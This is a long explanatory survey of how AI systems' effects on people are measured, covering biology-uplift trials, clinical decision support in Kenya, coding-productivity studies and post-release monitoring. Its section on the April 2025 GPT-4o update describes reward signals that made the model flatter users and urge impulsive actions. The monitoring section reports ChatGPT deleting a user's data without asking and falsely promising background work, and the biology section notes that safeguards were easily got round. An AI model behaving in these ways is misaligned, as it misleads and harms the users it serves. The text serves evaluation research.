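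The benefit to students is compatible with the British trial's result because the comparison groups differed. Students on the waiting list got nothing, while the British control group had a pleasant conversation with GPT-4o. If Flourish had been compared with a chatbot that discussed films, its advantage might have shrunk or vanished. But the app may work because it prompts people to do things with others, which a single conversation about a problem may not achieve. Cachia and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of the app's content from the effect of taking part in something.

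### Two experiments with biology novices

Misuse raises a different question, because a user may be happy with a result that harms other people. The question is whether a model provides uplift, meaning that it lets someone do harmful things they couldn't do with the resources already available. The ten-person study at Los Alamos was too small to answer this. Two larger experiments from February 2026 tested novices on biology tasks chosen for their relevance to misuse, and their results seem at first to disagree.

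Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave people problems to solve on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten participants with no scientific background alternated between using models and using the internet alone. Another 47 had a scientific or technical background and programming experience, and most did one task in one of the two conditions. Participants with access to models could use several at once, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and, later in the study, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.

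Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices without them. The novices with models also beat experts on three of the four question sets that had expert scores. The experts had only the internet, so a novice with a model might not beat an expert who also had one.

Models working alone often did even better than the novices who used them. The novices seem to have got less from the models than they could have, as did people who used chatbots for medical advice or exam questions. 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty in getting the information they needed despite the models' safeguards. A refusal rate based on single requests is a poor guide to what someone can get from several models over several hours.

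The ratio is hard to interpret without the underlying scores. A rise from 5% to 21% and a rise from 20% to 83% both give a ratio of about 4.16, but the second would worry a security official more. The study also had weaknesses that could have inflated the effect. Participants knew which condition they were in, the less technical group had ten people, and some participants, though novices in biology, had experience testing models or writing prompts.

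Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested the question in a real laboratory. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either models and the internet or the internet alone. Participants worked without human guidance in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, and the people who marked the results didn't know which group each participant was in. The models came from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with their extra safety filters turned off. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI before being assigned to a group.

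The main outcome, fixed in advance, was completing three core tasks. Only nine people managed it.

| | Computer-based study | Laboratory trial |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 57 novices | 153 novices (77 with models, 76 without) |
| Time | Up to 13 hours per task | Eight weeks |
| Outcome | Accuracy of answers | Completion of three core tasks |
| Main result | 4.16 times as accurate with models | 5.2% with models, 6.6% without |
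| Ratio of the two groups (95% interval) | 2.63 to 6.87 | 0.24 to 2.62 |

The laboratory trial found no significant benefit, but its interval doesn't rule out that models more than doubled the chance of success. With so few successes in either group, a study would need roughly 320 people per group to detect a doubling reliably.

Hong and colleagues then combined the results of all five tasks in the trial to get a more sensitive estimate. It suggests that models make success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). Participants with models also tended to get further through each task's steps, even when they didn't finish. The results fit a modest benefit better than no benefit, although the team chose the combined analysis only after seeing the data.

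Over the eight weeks, participants with models became less convinced that the models were helping, while those without became more convinced that models would have helped. A survey of people who had never tried models for this kind of work would have overestimated how much they help.

### Why both results can hold

In the computer-based study, participants had to produce answers, so a novice could submit a model's whole reply if they recognised it as good. In the laboratory, participants had to carry out the work by hand, notice when something had gone wrong and try again, and a model couldn't do those things for them even if it gave the right answer. High scores on tests of biological knowledge may therefore overstate how much practical help a model gives a beginner.

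The length of the trial may also have helped the group without models to catch up. Suppose that over eight weeks 90% of people with only the internet find adequate instructions, compared with 99% of people with a model, and that 7% of those with instructions can carry them out. The completion rates would be 6.3% and 6.9%, a difference that would be hard to notice even though nearly everyone with a model had found adequate instructions. If the trial lasted a single afternoon, few people would find the instructions unaided, and the same model might look indispensable.

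Chance may also explain some of the contrast, but probably not all of it. The interval for the combined laboratory estimate ends at 2.62, just below where the interval for the computer-based study begins. But the two ratios measure different things, so there is no reason to expect them to match.

Hong and colleagues' result applies to beginners using the models of mid-2025. The beginners' main obstacle seems to have been practical skill, which a trained biologist already has. A model might help a biologist more than a beginner, by filling in the gaps in their knowledge, or less, because they have fewer gaps. The trial included no experts, so it can't show which is true. It also didn't include people with a strong motive, a team or more than eight weeks. But participants were given a fully equipped laboratory, which made that part of the task easier than it would be for a real attacker.

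Developers have since released more capable models, and people have had more practice using them. A newer model might be better at spotting a mistake in a photograph or working out why an attempt failed, which is where beginners working alone most need help. A developer that cited the 2025 result as evidence that its current model is safe would be assuming that these changes make no difference. It could test that assumption by repeating the tasks with the new model and including some experienced participants.

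## Trials in clinics, classrooms and workplaces

The beginners in the laboratory trial used real equipment, but researchers set their tasks. In a field trial, people use a model for work, study or care that would have happened without the trial. Clinicians use it while other patients wait, for example, and programmers use it on code they will have to maintain. Researchers can then measure outcomes that matter in themselves, such as whether patients recover, which the British medical advice trial couldn't do. But many other things also affect those outcomes.

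### An AI safety net in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers, who train for three years and then spend a year as supervised interns, see most of its patients. In 2024 Penda gave them AI Consult, a tool that used a language model to comment on a visit when the officer clicked a button. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports that officers used it in only about 60% of visits and often ignored correct advice.

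Penda's second version runs in the background and uses GPT-4o to check each part of the electronic record, such as the diagnosis, when an officer finishes it. A green tick means the check found no problems, and a yellow bell marks advice that the officer can open or ignore. A red alert pops up, and the officer has to acknowledge it before continuing but can still reject the advice.

From January to April 2025, Penda gave this version of AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of the officers at each of 15 clinics. The study covered 39,849 visits, and 108 physicians who knew nothing about the tool checked the records of 5,666 of those visits for errors. In the main study period, which began in March, officers with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors (95% interval 7% to 24%) and 13% fewer treatment errors (7% to 18%).

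The benefit seems to have depended on how Penda introduced the tool. In the first month, officers had some training but little further encouragement, and treatment errors fell by only 4%, which could easily be chance. Officers left red alerts unresolved almost as often as the comparison group, whose alerts the software recorded but didn't show. Penda then had managers and respected colleagues coach the officers, and told each officer how they compared with the others. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert fell from 35–40% to 20%, while it stayed at about 40% in the comparison group. Penda had also made the tool faster during the first month, so coaching may not explain all of the improvement. The underlying model, GPT-4o, was the same throughout, so its benchmark scores could not have predicted the change.

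The error rates call for some caution because the physicians judged only the written record. Officers with the tool wrote longer notes, so some of the errors it appeared to prevent may have been gaps in the notes rather than in the care. Pairs of physicians also agreed only modestly on whether a visit contained an error (kappa 0.22 to 0.29). OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

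The study found no clear benefit to patients. In phone calls eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group. Chance could explain the difference, and Penda reached fewer than 40% of the patients.

### A trial of patients' recovery

Four days after that study ended, a largely different team began a trial to measure what happened to patients. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues published the results in *Nature Medicine* in 2026 as *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. In this cluster-randomised trial, the researchers randomly assigned whole groups of patients, with each group made up of the patients one officer saw. They did this because an officer who used the tool's advice for one patient would be likely to remember it when treating the next.

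The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with the same symptoms, needing unplanned emergency care, and being harmed by a missed diagnosis or a wrong prescription. Researchers phoned patients on days 3 and 14, and family physicians who didn't know which group a patient belonged to decided which cases counted as failures.

| | 2025 study | 2026 trial |
|---|---|---|
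| Size | 39,849 visits, 106 officers, 15 clinics | 9,691 patients, 103 officers, 16 clinics |
| Assignment | By chance, officer by officer | By chance, officer by officer |
| Main outcome | Errors that physicians found in records | Treatment failure within 14 days |
| Encouragement to use the tool | Coaching and personal feedback | No added incentives |
| Patients followed up | About 39% | About 99% |
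| Main result | 16% fewer diagnostic errors, 13% fewer treatment errors | Failure rate of 2.2% with the tool, 2.0% without |
| Funder | OpenAI | Gates Foundation |

The difference in failure rates was not statistically significant. It was also in the opposite direction from the trial's main estimate, an adjusted odds ratio of 0.77, meaning the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI Consult. The adjustment accounts for differences between clinics and between officers, which was important because the groups were unevenly spread across clinics. At one clinic, 1,088 patients saw an officer with the tool and 401 saw an officer without it, while at another the numbers were 90 and 585.

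An invented example with two clinics shows how this can reverse a result.

| Treatment failures | With the tool | Without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with sicker patients | 90 of 3,000 (3.0%) | 40 of 1,000 (4.0%) |
| Clinic with healthier patients | 8 of 1,000 (0.8%) | 30 of 3,000 (1.0%) |
| Both clinics | 98 of 4,000 (2.45%) | 70 of 4,000 (1.75%) |

The tool does better in each clinic but looks worse overall, because most of its patients come from the clinic where more people fail to recover. In the real trial, the estimate favoured AI Consult at 14 of the 16 clinics. But the 95% interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.55 to 1.08, so the tool could plausibly have led to anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more.

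The officers' decisions did improve, according to experts who reviewed 2,000 records without knowing who had used the tool. With the tool, the odds of a better rating were 1.74 times as high for the diagnosis and 1.71 times as high for the treatment plan. The trial supports the 2025 finding about decisions and had a different funder and panel, though the experts were again judging records.

### Why better decisions didn't clearly help patients

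Most people who visit a primary care clinic get better whatever the clinician does. Judging by the 2025 figures, the physicians found treatment errors in about 57% of visits without the tool, but only 4.3% of the patients Penda reached said they weren't feeling better. Most of these errors therefore had no effect that patients noticed within eight days. Alastair Denniston, one of the trial's researchers, says in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* that better reasoning may change outcomes only slightly when many conditions clear up by themselves.

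The expert panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated 92% of them definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and 4% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Yet officers fully followed the advice in only 19.5% of these cases and ignored it in 23.2%. In the 2025 study, visits lasted about three minutes longer with the tool, but in the trial the median visit lasted 11 minutes in both groups. This may mean that officers paid less attention to the alerts without the coaching.

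The comparison group may also have benefited from AI Consult. Officers in the two groups worked in the same buildings and could swap ideas. Some officers in the comparison group had probably just spent weeks using the tool, because the trial began soon after the earlier study. Korom and colleagues had found that users made fewer mistakes even before an alert appeared, so former users may have kept some of the benefit.

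Finally, the trial was too small to detect a modest effect. Agweyu and colleagues planned it to detect a fall in treatment failure from 2% to 1%, a large effect to expect from software that only gives advice. Detecting a fall from 2% to 1.5%, close to the size of the trial's estimate, would require about 32,000 patients, after allowing for similarity between patients who see the same officer.

Rarer outcomes need even more. In the comparison group, 17 of 4,654 patients (about 0.36%) died or went into hospital. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall of a quarter, to 0.27%, a trial would need in each group

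n = (1.960 + 0.842)² × (0.0036 × 0.9964 + 0.0027 × 0.9973) / (0.0036 − 0.0027)² ≈ 60,900

That is about 122,000 patients in total, or 183,000 with the same allowance for patients who share an officer. Two independent academics did a more careful calculation for the trial's sponsor and also concluded that more than 100,000 patients might be needed. The team decided not to extend the trial.

A trial that measures a more common outcome would need fewer patients, but that outcome may be the wrong thing to measure. Patient satisfaction is easy to measure, and it was the same in both groups of the trial. In the 2025 study, patients whose officer gave them inappropriate medicine were less likely to seek care elsewhere (7.9%) than patients who got only appropriate medicine (12.3%). Korom and colleagues suggest that patients were judging whether they got the medicine they felt they needed. A clinic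 that judged quality by how many patients sought care elsewhere might reward unnecessary prescriptions.

A manager might still reasonably adopt AI Consult. It cost about $0.04 per patient to run, and antibiotic spending was about $0.15 per patient lower when clinicians had it. But the researchers analysed costs only after the trial, and the $0.04 excludes building the software and training staff. The trial found no sign that the tool was harming patients, though it was too small to rule out rare harm.

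### A chatbot that interviews patients before a visit

Unlike AI Consult, which communicates only with clinicians, Google's AMIE interviews patients directly. Google tested it at one hospital without a comparison group. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), 100 patients with urgent appointments at a Boston clinic chatted with AMIE up to five days beforehand. AMIE asked about their symptoms and suggested possible diagnoses. Each patient's own clinician received the transcript and a summary before the visit.

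A doctor watched every conversation live and could stop it if there was a risk of harm, but none had to. In three conversations, the doctor added information, such as when the patient should seek emergency care. This is encouraging, but 100 conversations without a stop are too few to rule out that about 3% would need one, which would be far too high for a service without a doctor watching.

For the 98 patients who kept their appointments, reviewers compared AMIE's suggestions with the diagnosis in each patient's records eight weeks later. AMIE's first suggestion was right, or very close, in 56% of cases, and its list of up to seven included the diagnosis in 90%. Other doctors, who weren't told the source, rated AMIE's diagnoses and treatment plans about as highly as the clinicians', but found the clinicians' plans more practical and better value for money.

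These comparisons aren't fully independent, because most clinicians could read AMIE's suggestions before making their own diagnosis. In 52 of the 98 cases, no diagnostic test confirmed the final diagnosis, so a clinician's agreement with AMIE could have made AMIE look right. The patients were also easier than average for a chatbot. They spoke English, used a computer, had a single complaint and had already been judged not to need emergency care. The study also excluded pregnancy and mental health problems.

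The study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether AMIE improved anyone's care. It was meant to find out whether such conversations were safe and practical enough for a larger test. In February, Schaekermann and Chen (2026) announced that test in *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care*. The randomised trial across the United States with the healthcare company Included Health, which still needed ethics board approval at the time, is meant to compare Google's AI with standard practice in online appointments. The Penda trial suggests that an effect on patients' health may be hard to show even in a large study.

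### Developers who thought AI had made them faster

Time is easier to measure than health, and METR used it as the measure in a trial of AI coding tools. METR's later review of AI-written patches helps to explain the trial's result. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 programmers and asked them to list real tasks from open-source projects they already worked on. The programmers had contributed to these projects for an average of five years, and the projects averaged over a million lines of code.

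For each of 246 tasks, the researchers decided at random whether the developer could use AI. When AI was allowed, most developers used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Developers recorded how long each task took, including any changes reviewers requested. Fixing the list of tasks in advance prevented the common error of treating more lines of code or more finished tasks as higher productivity. AI can increase both counts simply by writing wordy code or encouraging people to split their work into smaller pieces.

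The researchers calculated

change in time = average time with AI allowed / average time without AI − 1

The developers took 19% longer to complete tasks with AI than without it (95% interval, 2% to 39% longer). They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after the study they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted savings of almost 40%.

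The result applies to the tools of early 2025 and to developers who knew their code very well and worked on projects with strict standards, where a model has less to add than it would for a newcomer. Becker and colleagues warned at the time that later models might speed up the same developers. The gap between what the developers believed and what was measured may be the more lasting finding, since it means a company can't find out whether AI saves time merely by asking its staff.

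### When people won't work without AI

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, February 2026) reported that the second trial's results were unreliable. Returning developers took an estimated 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more), and new recruits took an estimated 4% less (interval from 15% less to 9% more).

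The main problem was that many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, perhaps also because METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they kept some tasks out of the study because they might have to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand (METR, 2026).

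Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI. With AI, six would take nine hours each and the other four would take two hours each, so the total would fall from 100 hours to 62, a saving of 38%. If the developer submits only the first six, the trial will measure a fall from 60 hours to 54, a saving of 10%. This happens even if random assignment works perfectly, because the trial leaves out the tasks where AI helps most.

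Time had also become harder to measure, because some developers did something else while an AI agent worked on a task, and it was unclear how many hours to count. METR concluded that AI was probably speeding developers up by early 2026, but that the trial provided very weak evidence of how much.

METR has also tried several substitutes for such trials. In one (METR, 2026), it took 5,305 records of seven staff members' work with the coding agent Claude Code and had a language model estimate how long each task would have taken without AI. The estimated time savings ranged from a factor of about 1.5 to 13, depending on the person. METR treats these figures as a rough upper limit, partly because people with a fast assistant take on tasks they would otherwise have skipped.

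A survey of 349 technical workers by METR (2026) asked about value as well as speed, because the two can differ. A researcher might use AI to make a chart in an hour instead of two days, but gain little if the chart doesn't matter much. The typical respondent said AI made them three times as fast but raised the value of their work by only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording. Even these estimates may be too high. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and its own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported smaller gains than any other group. METR could check the public work of two people who had reported at least a tenfold increase in value, and judged that both had overstated it.

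The most promising substitute is to compare two AI models with each other instead of comparing work with and without AI. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make the same training program run faster, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Participants didn't have to work without AI and couldn't leave out awkward tasks. But the pilot used only one task, whose result was easy to measure, and it can't show how much faster either group was than people working without AI.

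Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied records from 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. They compared changes in work at firms that had adopted the tools with changes at firms that hadn't yet. Coding productivity rose more than software output, partly because colleagues had to review the extra code. With AI agents, reviews took longer and more of the code needed revision. The firms chose when to adopt AI, so the study is weaker evidence of cause than a randomised trial. However, it includes the time colleagues spend reviewing code, which trials of individual developers can miss.

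Faster research matters especially at AI companies because it could speed up AI progress itself. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR used evidence from inside one company, with no comparison group, and estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and that METR tentatively credits AI assistance with about 80% of the current acceleration. Outsiders can't fully check METR's reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

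### How to test an AI tutor

In a classroom, as in Penda's clinics, a trial's result can depend on how much people use the tool. Suppose an AI tutor raises maths scores by 0.30 standard deviations among pupils who use it twice a week, enough to move an average pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 62nd. If teachers lead the sessions and every pupil takes part, a trial should find a gain of about 0.30. If use is optional and only one pupil in ten takes it up, the average gain falls to 0.03.

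A trial in which few students use an AI tutor is still useful to a school deciding whether to buy it, because the school needs to know that students may not open it. But a developer can learn little from such a trial about how well the tutor teaches.

An AI tutor could also harm students who let it do work they need to practise themselves, and a trial may miss this if it measures the wrong outcome. Suppose access to a tutor raises homework marks from 70 to 85 but lowers marks in an exam without AI from 65 to 60. If each counts for half of the final grade, the grade rises from 67.5 to 72.5, even though students do worse without AI.

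Even if pupils' exam scores improve, the AI tutor might not be the cause, because teacher-led sessions also give pupils a teacher's attention and extra practice.

Researchers could separate these effects by randomly assigning classes to teacher-led sessions with the tutor, the same sessions without it, or free access to the tutor. Every student would then take the same exam without AI. Comparing the first two groups would show what the tutor adds to the sessions, and comparing the first and third would show how much difference the teacher-led sessions make.

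### NIST's test in imitation of everyday use

Field trials usually study one product in one place, which makes it hard to compare products or to know what results a cheaper test would have given. NIST tried to make both comparisons possible in its pilot with the television guide, meal planner and travel planner. The pilot was part of the Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) programme. Amironesei, Godil and colleagues report that five organisations submitted seven applications, which NIST evaluated with fixed prompts, red teaming and field testing.

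Red teamers tried to make the travel planner state falsehoods, such as directions for driving from San Diego to Honolulu. Field testers used the same planner to plan a trip of their own choosing and sent as many messages as they liked. Trained annotators then judged the conversations from all three kinds of test, and the human testers filled in questionnaires.

NIST describes field testing as taking place under "pseudo-real world conditions". Testers chose their own topics and words, so the test could reveal requests and misunderstandings that people writing fixed prompts hadn't thought of. But NIST gave them the scenario, and no real holiday depended on the answers. Testers reported in a questionnaire how likely they were to cook the meal or take the trip, not whether they did. A trip planner that recommended a closed museum could still have received a good score, because testers wouldn't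 have gone there and found it closed.

The pilot shows why it is useful to have both testers and annotators, since users can easily miss a problem. In field testing, annotators gave the travel planner a risk score of 3.06 out of 10, while testers' answers gave it 1.67. For the meal planner, the scores were 3.56 and 2.03. The two groups answered different questions, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable. The television guide's testers reported no spoilers, but someone who hasn't seen the end of a series can't always tell when a chatbot has given it away. Annotators scored the guide 3.26 for breaking its rules, though some of that may be for withholding harmless information, which also counted as a violation.

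## What appears after release

NIST's field testers planned trips but never took them, whereas people act on a model's answers after it is released. There are also far more users than any trial could recruit. A fault that affects one conversation in 10,000 would probably not appear in a trial of 1,000 conversations, but it would occur about 100 times a day in a service with a million daily conversations. Case reports, records of use and surveys can reveal such faults. They usually lack a comparison group, so they are more useful for finding problems than for measuring a model's effect on people.

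### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented case is an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the updated model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

OpenAI trains such updates by reinforcement learning, with reward signals for whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the Model Spec (OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave), and whether users like it. The weight given to each signal affects how the model behaves. The April update combined several changes, including a new way of handling memory, fresher data and an extra reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but the company believes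 that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Changes that are harmless alone can be harmful together. Suppose the main reward signal gives a frank answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' thumbs ratings give them 0.5 and 0.8. If thumbs ratings make up 25% of the total reward, the frank answer scores higher, 0.725 to 0.65. If they make up 50%, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.70 to 0.65. Two changes that each moved 25% of the weight to users' approval could therefore pass separate tests but together make the model favour flattery.

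Before launch, the update went through four kinds of checks. The last was an A/B test, in which a company gives a small share of its users the new version and compares their reactions with those of users who have the old one.

| Check | What it examined | What it showed |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Fixed tests of maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Results generally looked good |
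| Hands-on testing by in-house experts | How the model felt to talk to | Some testers said it felt slightly off, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy |
| Safety evaluations | Mainly help for malicious users, plus answers on subjects such as suicide and health | OpenAI reports no failure, but no test tracked sycophancy |
| A/B test | Thumbs, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use | Users seemed to like the new version |

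OpenAI launched the update despite the testers' unease because the users who had tried it responded well, and later called the decision "the wrong call".

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from early usage and feedback that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation) to reduce the worst effects, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI doesn't say which signals led it to this conclusion, so it is hard to know whether a longer A/B test would have caught the problem.

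### Why users' approval was the wrong signal

Of the four checks, the A/B test was the closest to real use, since real users asked their own questions and didn't have to imagine a situation. It still failed because it measured the wrong outcome.

People who press thumbs-up judge a reply before acting on it. If the reply encourages them to send an angry message to their boss, the harm comes later, perhaps after the test has ended, and some of it affects the boss. Usage figures have the same weakness, since people may return more often to a model that flatters them, as the experiments by Cheng and colleagues suggest.

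The A/B test was also less independent of the training than it looked. The update had trained the model partly on thumbs data, and the test counted thumbs among its measures. A model that had learned to win approval at the expense of candour would do well on such a test because of that fault. The expert testers were few and their complaints vague, but their doubts were separate evidence because they hadn't supplied the new reward signal.

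An A/B test can still be useful if it measures something besides approval. Reviewers could score a random sample of conversations from both groups for flattery, without knowing which version each came from. The company could also ask users weeks later whether they regretted acting on the advice. Such a test would keep the benefit of random assignment.

OpenAI promised to add tests of sycophancy to its launch process and to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and bad personality as reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence was testers' judgment. It also promised to sometimes let volunteers try a model early, to improve its offline and A/B tests, and to announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations.

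OpenAI did add the sycophancy tests. Its system card for GPT-5, which describes the tests behind the August 2025 release, gave GPT-4o a sycophancy score of 0.145 and GPT-5's main model 0.052, where lower is better. It also reported that in early live use, the rate of sycophantic replies was 69% lower among free users and 75% lower among paying users than with the latest GPT-4o. These are OpenAI's own measurements, but they include the kind of live data that the April test lacked.

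OpenAI's promise to stop a launch on testers' judgment alone is harder to check. There appears to be no public case in which the company did this because of a model's manner, and outsiders might not hear of one.

### Looking for failures nobody predicted

Adding a test for sycophancy helps with that problem but not with others. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, describes a method OpenAI uses to find problems it didn't think to test for. The method is based on the idea that people react, sometimes without realizing it, when a model has let them down.

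AI judges search past production conversations for signs that the user's mood worsened. They then check whether ChatGPT did something wrong that might have caused this, quote the evidence and rate how serious the failing was. Software then groups similar cases so that researchers can see common themes. The method uses only conversations from people whose settings let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and the company says that it doesn't train models to improve the mood scores.

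A reviewer reading only the first reply might have missed any of the following three failures. One user made an ambiguous request for an Excel macro to delete selected data, and ChatGPT wrote code that deleted entire rows, without asking for clarification or making a backup. The user ran it and reported losing all their data. ChatGPT told another user it would work on a task in the background and gave delivery times, then said hours later that it couldn't do the work. A third user felt an earthquake and asked where it was centred, and the model repeatedly insisted on the wrong location.

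Conversations in which the user's mood worsened were about twice as likely to contain violations of the Model Spec. They are a good place to start looking for violations, but may contain only a small share of them. For example, if mood worsens in 5% of conversations, and 2% of those contain a violation compared with 1% of the rest, searching only those conversations would find less than a tenth of all violations.

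The method is especially weak at finding sycophancy, because a flattered user's mood tends to improve. Sheahan reports that judges found some failings users seemed not to notice, but only in conversations that had gone badly for another reason. In one, ChatGPT gave step-by-step advice on making a girl cry. The judges caught it because the user became anxious about whether she would reply, so they might have missed the same advice to a cheerful user.

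As a check, the judges compared three models without being told what to expect. They rated GPT-5 as making fewer untrue statements than GPT-4o but having a less casual tone, which matched complaints at the time. OpenAI also tested judges against human experts' labels on a mixture of production conversations and attempts to provoke bad behaviour. GPT-5 was a better judge than o3, which was better than the older o1.

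That test set contained a much higher share of bad behaviour than real traffic, which can make a judge look far more reliable than it will be in use. The table shows a hypothetical judge that catches 90% of real problems and wrongly flags 2% of harmless conversations.

| | Test set | Production |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Conversations with a real problem | 500 | 1,000 |
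| Real problems flagged | 450 | 900 |
| Harmless conversations flagged | 10 | 19,980 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 98% | 4% |

The judge is equally accurate in both columns. It would still be useful in production for narrowing a million conversations to about 21,000 for closer review, but counting every flag as a real case would overestimate how common the problem is about twentyfold.

### Anthropic's studies of use

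Anthropic studies conversations with its Claude models using Clio, a system it introduced in 2024. A model records the topic and other features of each conversation, software groups similar conversations, and a model then writes a description of each group that leaves out private details. Analysts see only groups that include enough different people, not the individual conversations. Anthropic first applied Clio to a million conversations. Clio recovered the known topics of nearly 20,000 invented conversations with 94% accuracy.

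An accuracy of 94% is enough to tell whether people use Claude more for programming than for cooking, but not to measure rare harms. In January 2026, Anthropic researchers published a study of how Claude might weaken people's judgment, based on 1.5 million conversations. They found a severe risk of distorting the user's view of reality in about one in 1,300 conversations, for example by confirming a conspiracy theory. A classifier that wrongly flagged one harmless conversation in 1,300 would produce that rate even if there were no real cases, so the figure depends heavily on how well the automated labels match human ones.

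The same researchers found that users tended to rate conversations with these risks more favourably than others. This is further evidence, from a different company and a much larger sample, that people can give higher ratings to worse conversations.

Neither company's method can show what would have happened without the model. A person who grows sadder while discussing a divorce might have grown just as sad talking to a friend. The records end with the conversation, so they rarely show whether someone went to hospital or sent the message. OpenAI's sample excludes people who withheld their data, who may have the most private problems. Neither company can study people who stopped using its product. Outsiders can't easily check the findings, because the companies can't publish the conversations without exposing their users.

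### A year with companion chatbots

Surveys can provide some information that conversation records lack. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 adult users of Character.AI, a service on which people talk to invented characters, romantic partners and advisers. They contacted the same people again about a year later and got 439 replies. The second survey covered how much time people spent with others in person, which the company's records wouldn't show. It also reached 108 people who had stopped using chatbots.

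People who used chatbots heavily at the start of the study tended to still do so a year later, and also to share more personal information with them and use them more for company. Their initial use was not directly related to their later well-being once the analysis accounted for their initial well-being. But people who were using chatbots heavily at the follow-up reported slightly lower well-being and less time with other people.

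The estimated effects are very small. Initial use one standard deviation higher was associated, through continued use, with well-being 0.03 standard deviations lower. That would move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 49th. The survey wasn't designed to detect serious harm to a few people.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the results partly to chatbots replacing human company. This is plausible, but the survey measured later chatbot use, time with people and well-being at the same time, and its first round did not measure time with people. Someone who lost a partner or moved to a new town could have become lonely first and then turned to a chatbot, and the statistical model would look much the same.

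Only 37% of the original participants came back, mostly because 59.5% of the original group were no longer active on Prolific, the website through which the researchers had recruited them. Of the about 478 people the team could still reach, roughly 92% took part. This is a very good response rate, but people who leave a recruitment website may differ from those who stay.

Each standard deviation increase in initial use was associated with about 37% lower odds of returning for the follow-up. People with higher initial well-being, men, and people in relationships were also less likely to return. The follow-up therefore lost many of the heaviest users, the group of most interest.

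The researchers tried to correct for dropout with Heckman selection. This method uses data from the first survey to estimate each person's chance of returning, then adds a term based on that chance to the main analysis. It works best with a factor that affects whether people return but is otherwise unrelated to the outcome. The number of tasks people had completed on Prolific could serve as this factor because it strongly predicted who came back. But people who do many online tasks may have more free time or less money, which could affect their well-being.

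No correction can recover what happened to the people who dropped out of the survey. The survey understates the harm if heavy users who became miserable were the most likely to drop out, but overstates it if those who left had made new friends and lost interest in both chatbots and surveys.

Self-selection also affected the first survey. Participants had to have used Character.AI for more than a month and talked to at least three characters, so the survey missed people who tried it briefly and disliked it. All were adults in the United States, although much of the public concern is about teenagers. Because the participants had chosen to use the service, comparing them with people who never did would raise the same doubts about cause. Random assignment would avoid these doubts, but few people would agree to start or stop using an AI companion for a year for a study.

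### Releasing a model in stages

Developers can limit the damage from unforeseen failures by letting a small group use a model before everyone else. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* divided a model's development and use into research, internal deployment and external deployment. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reports in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) that a model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before the model moves to the next stage.

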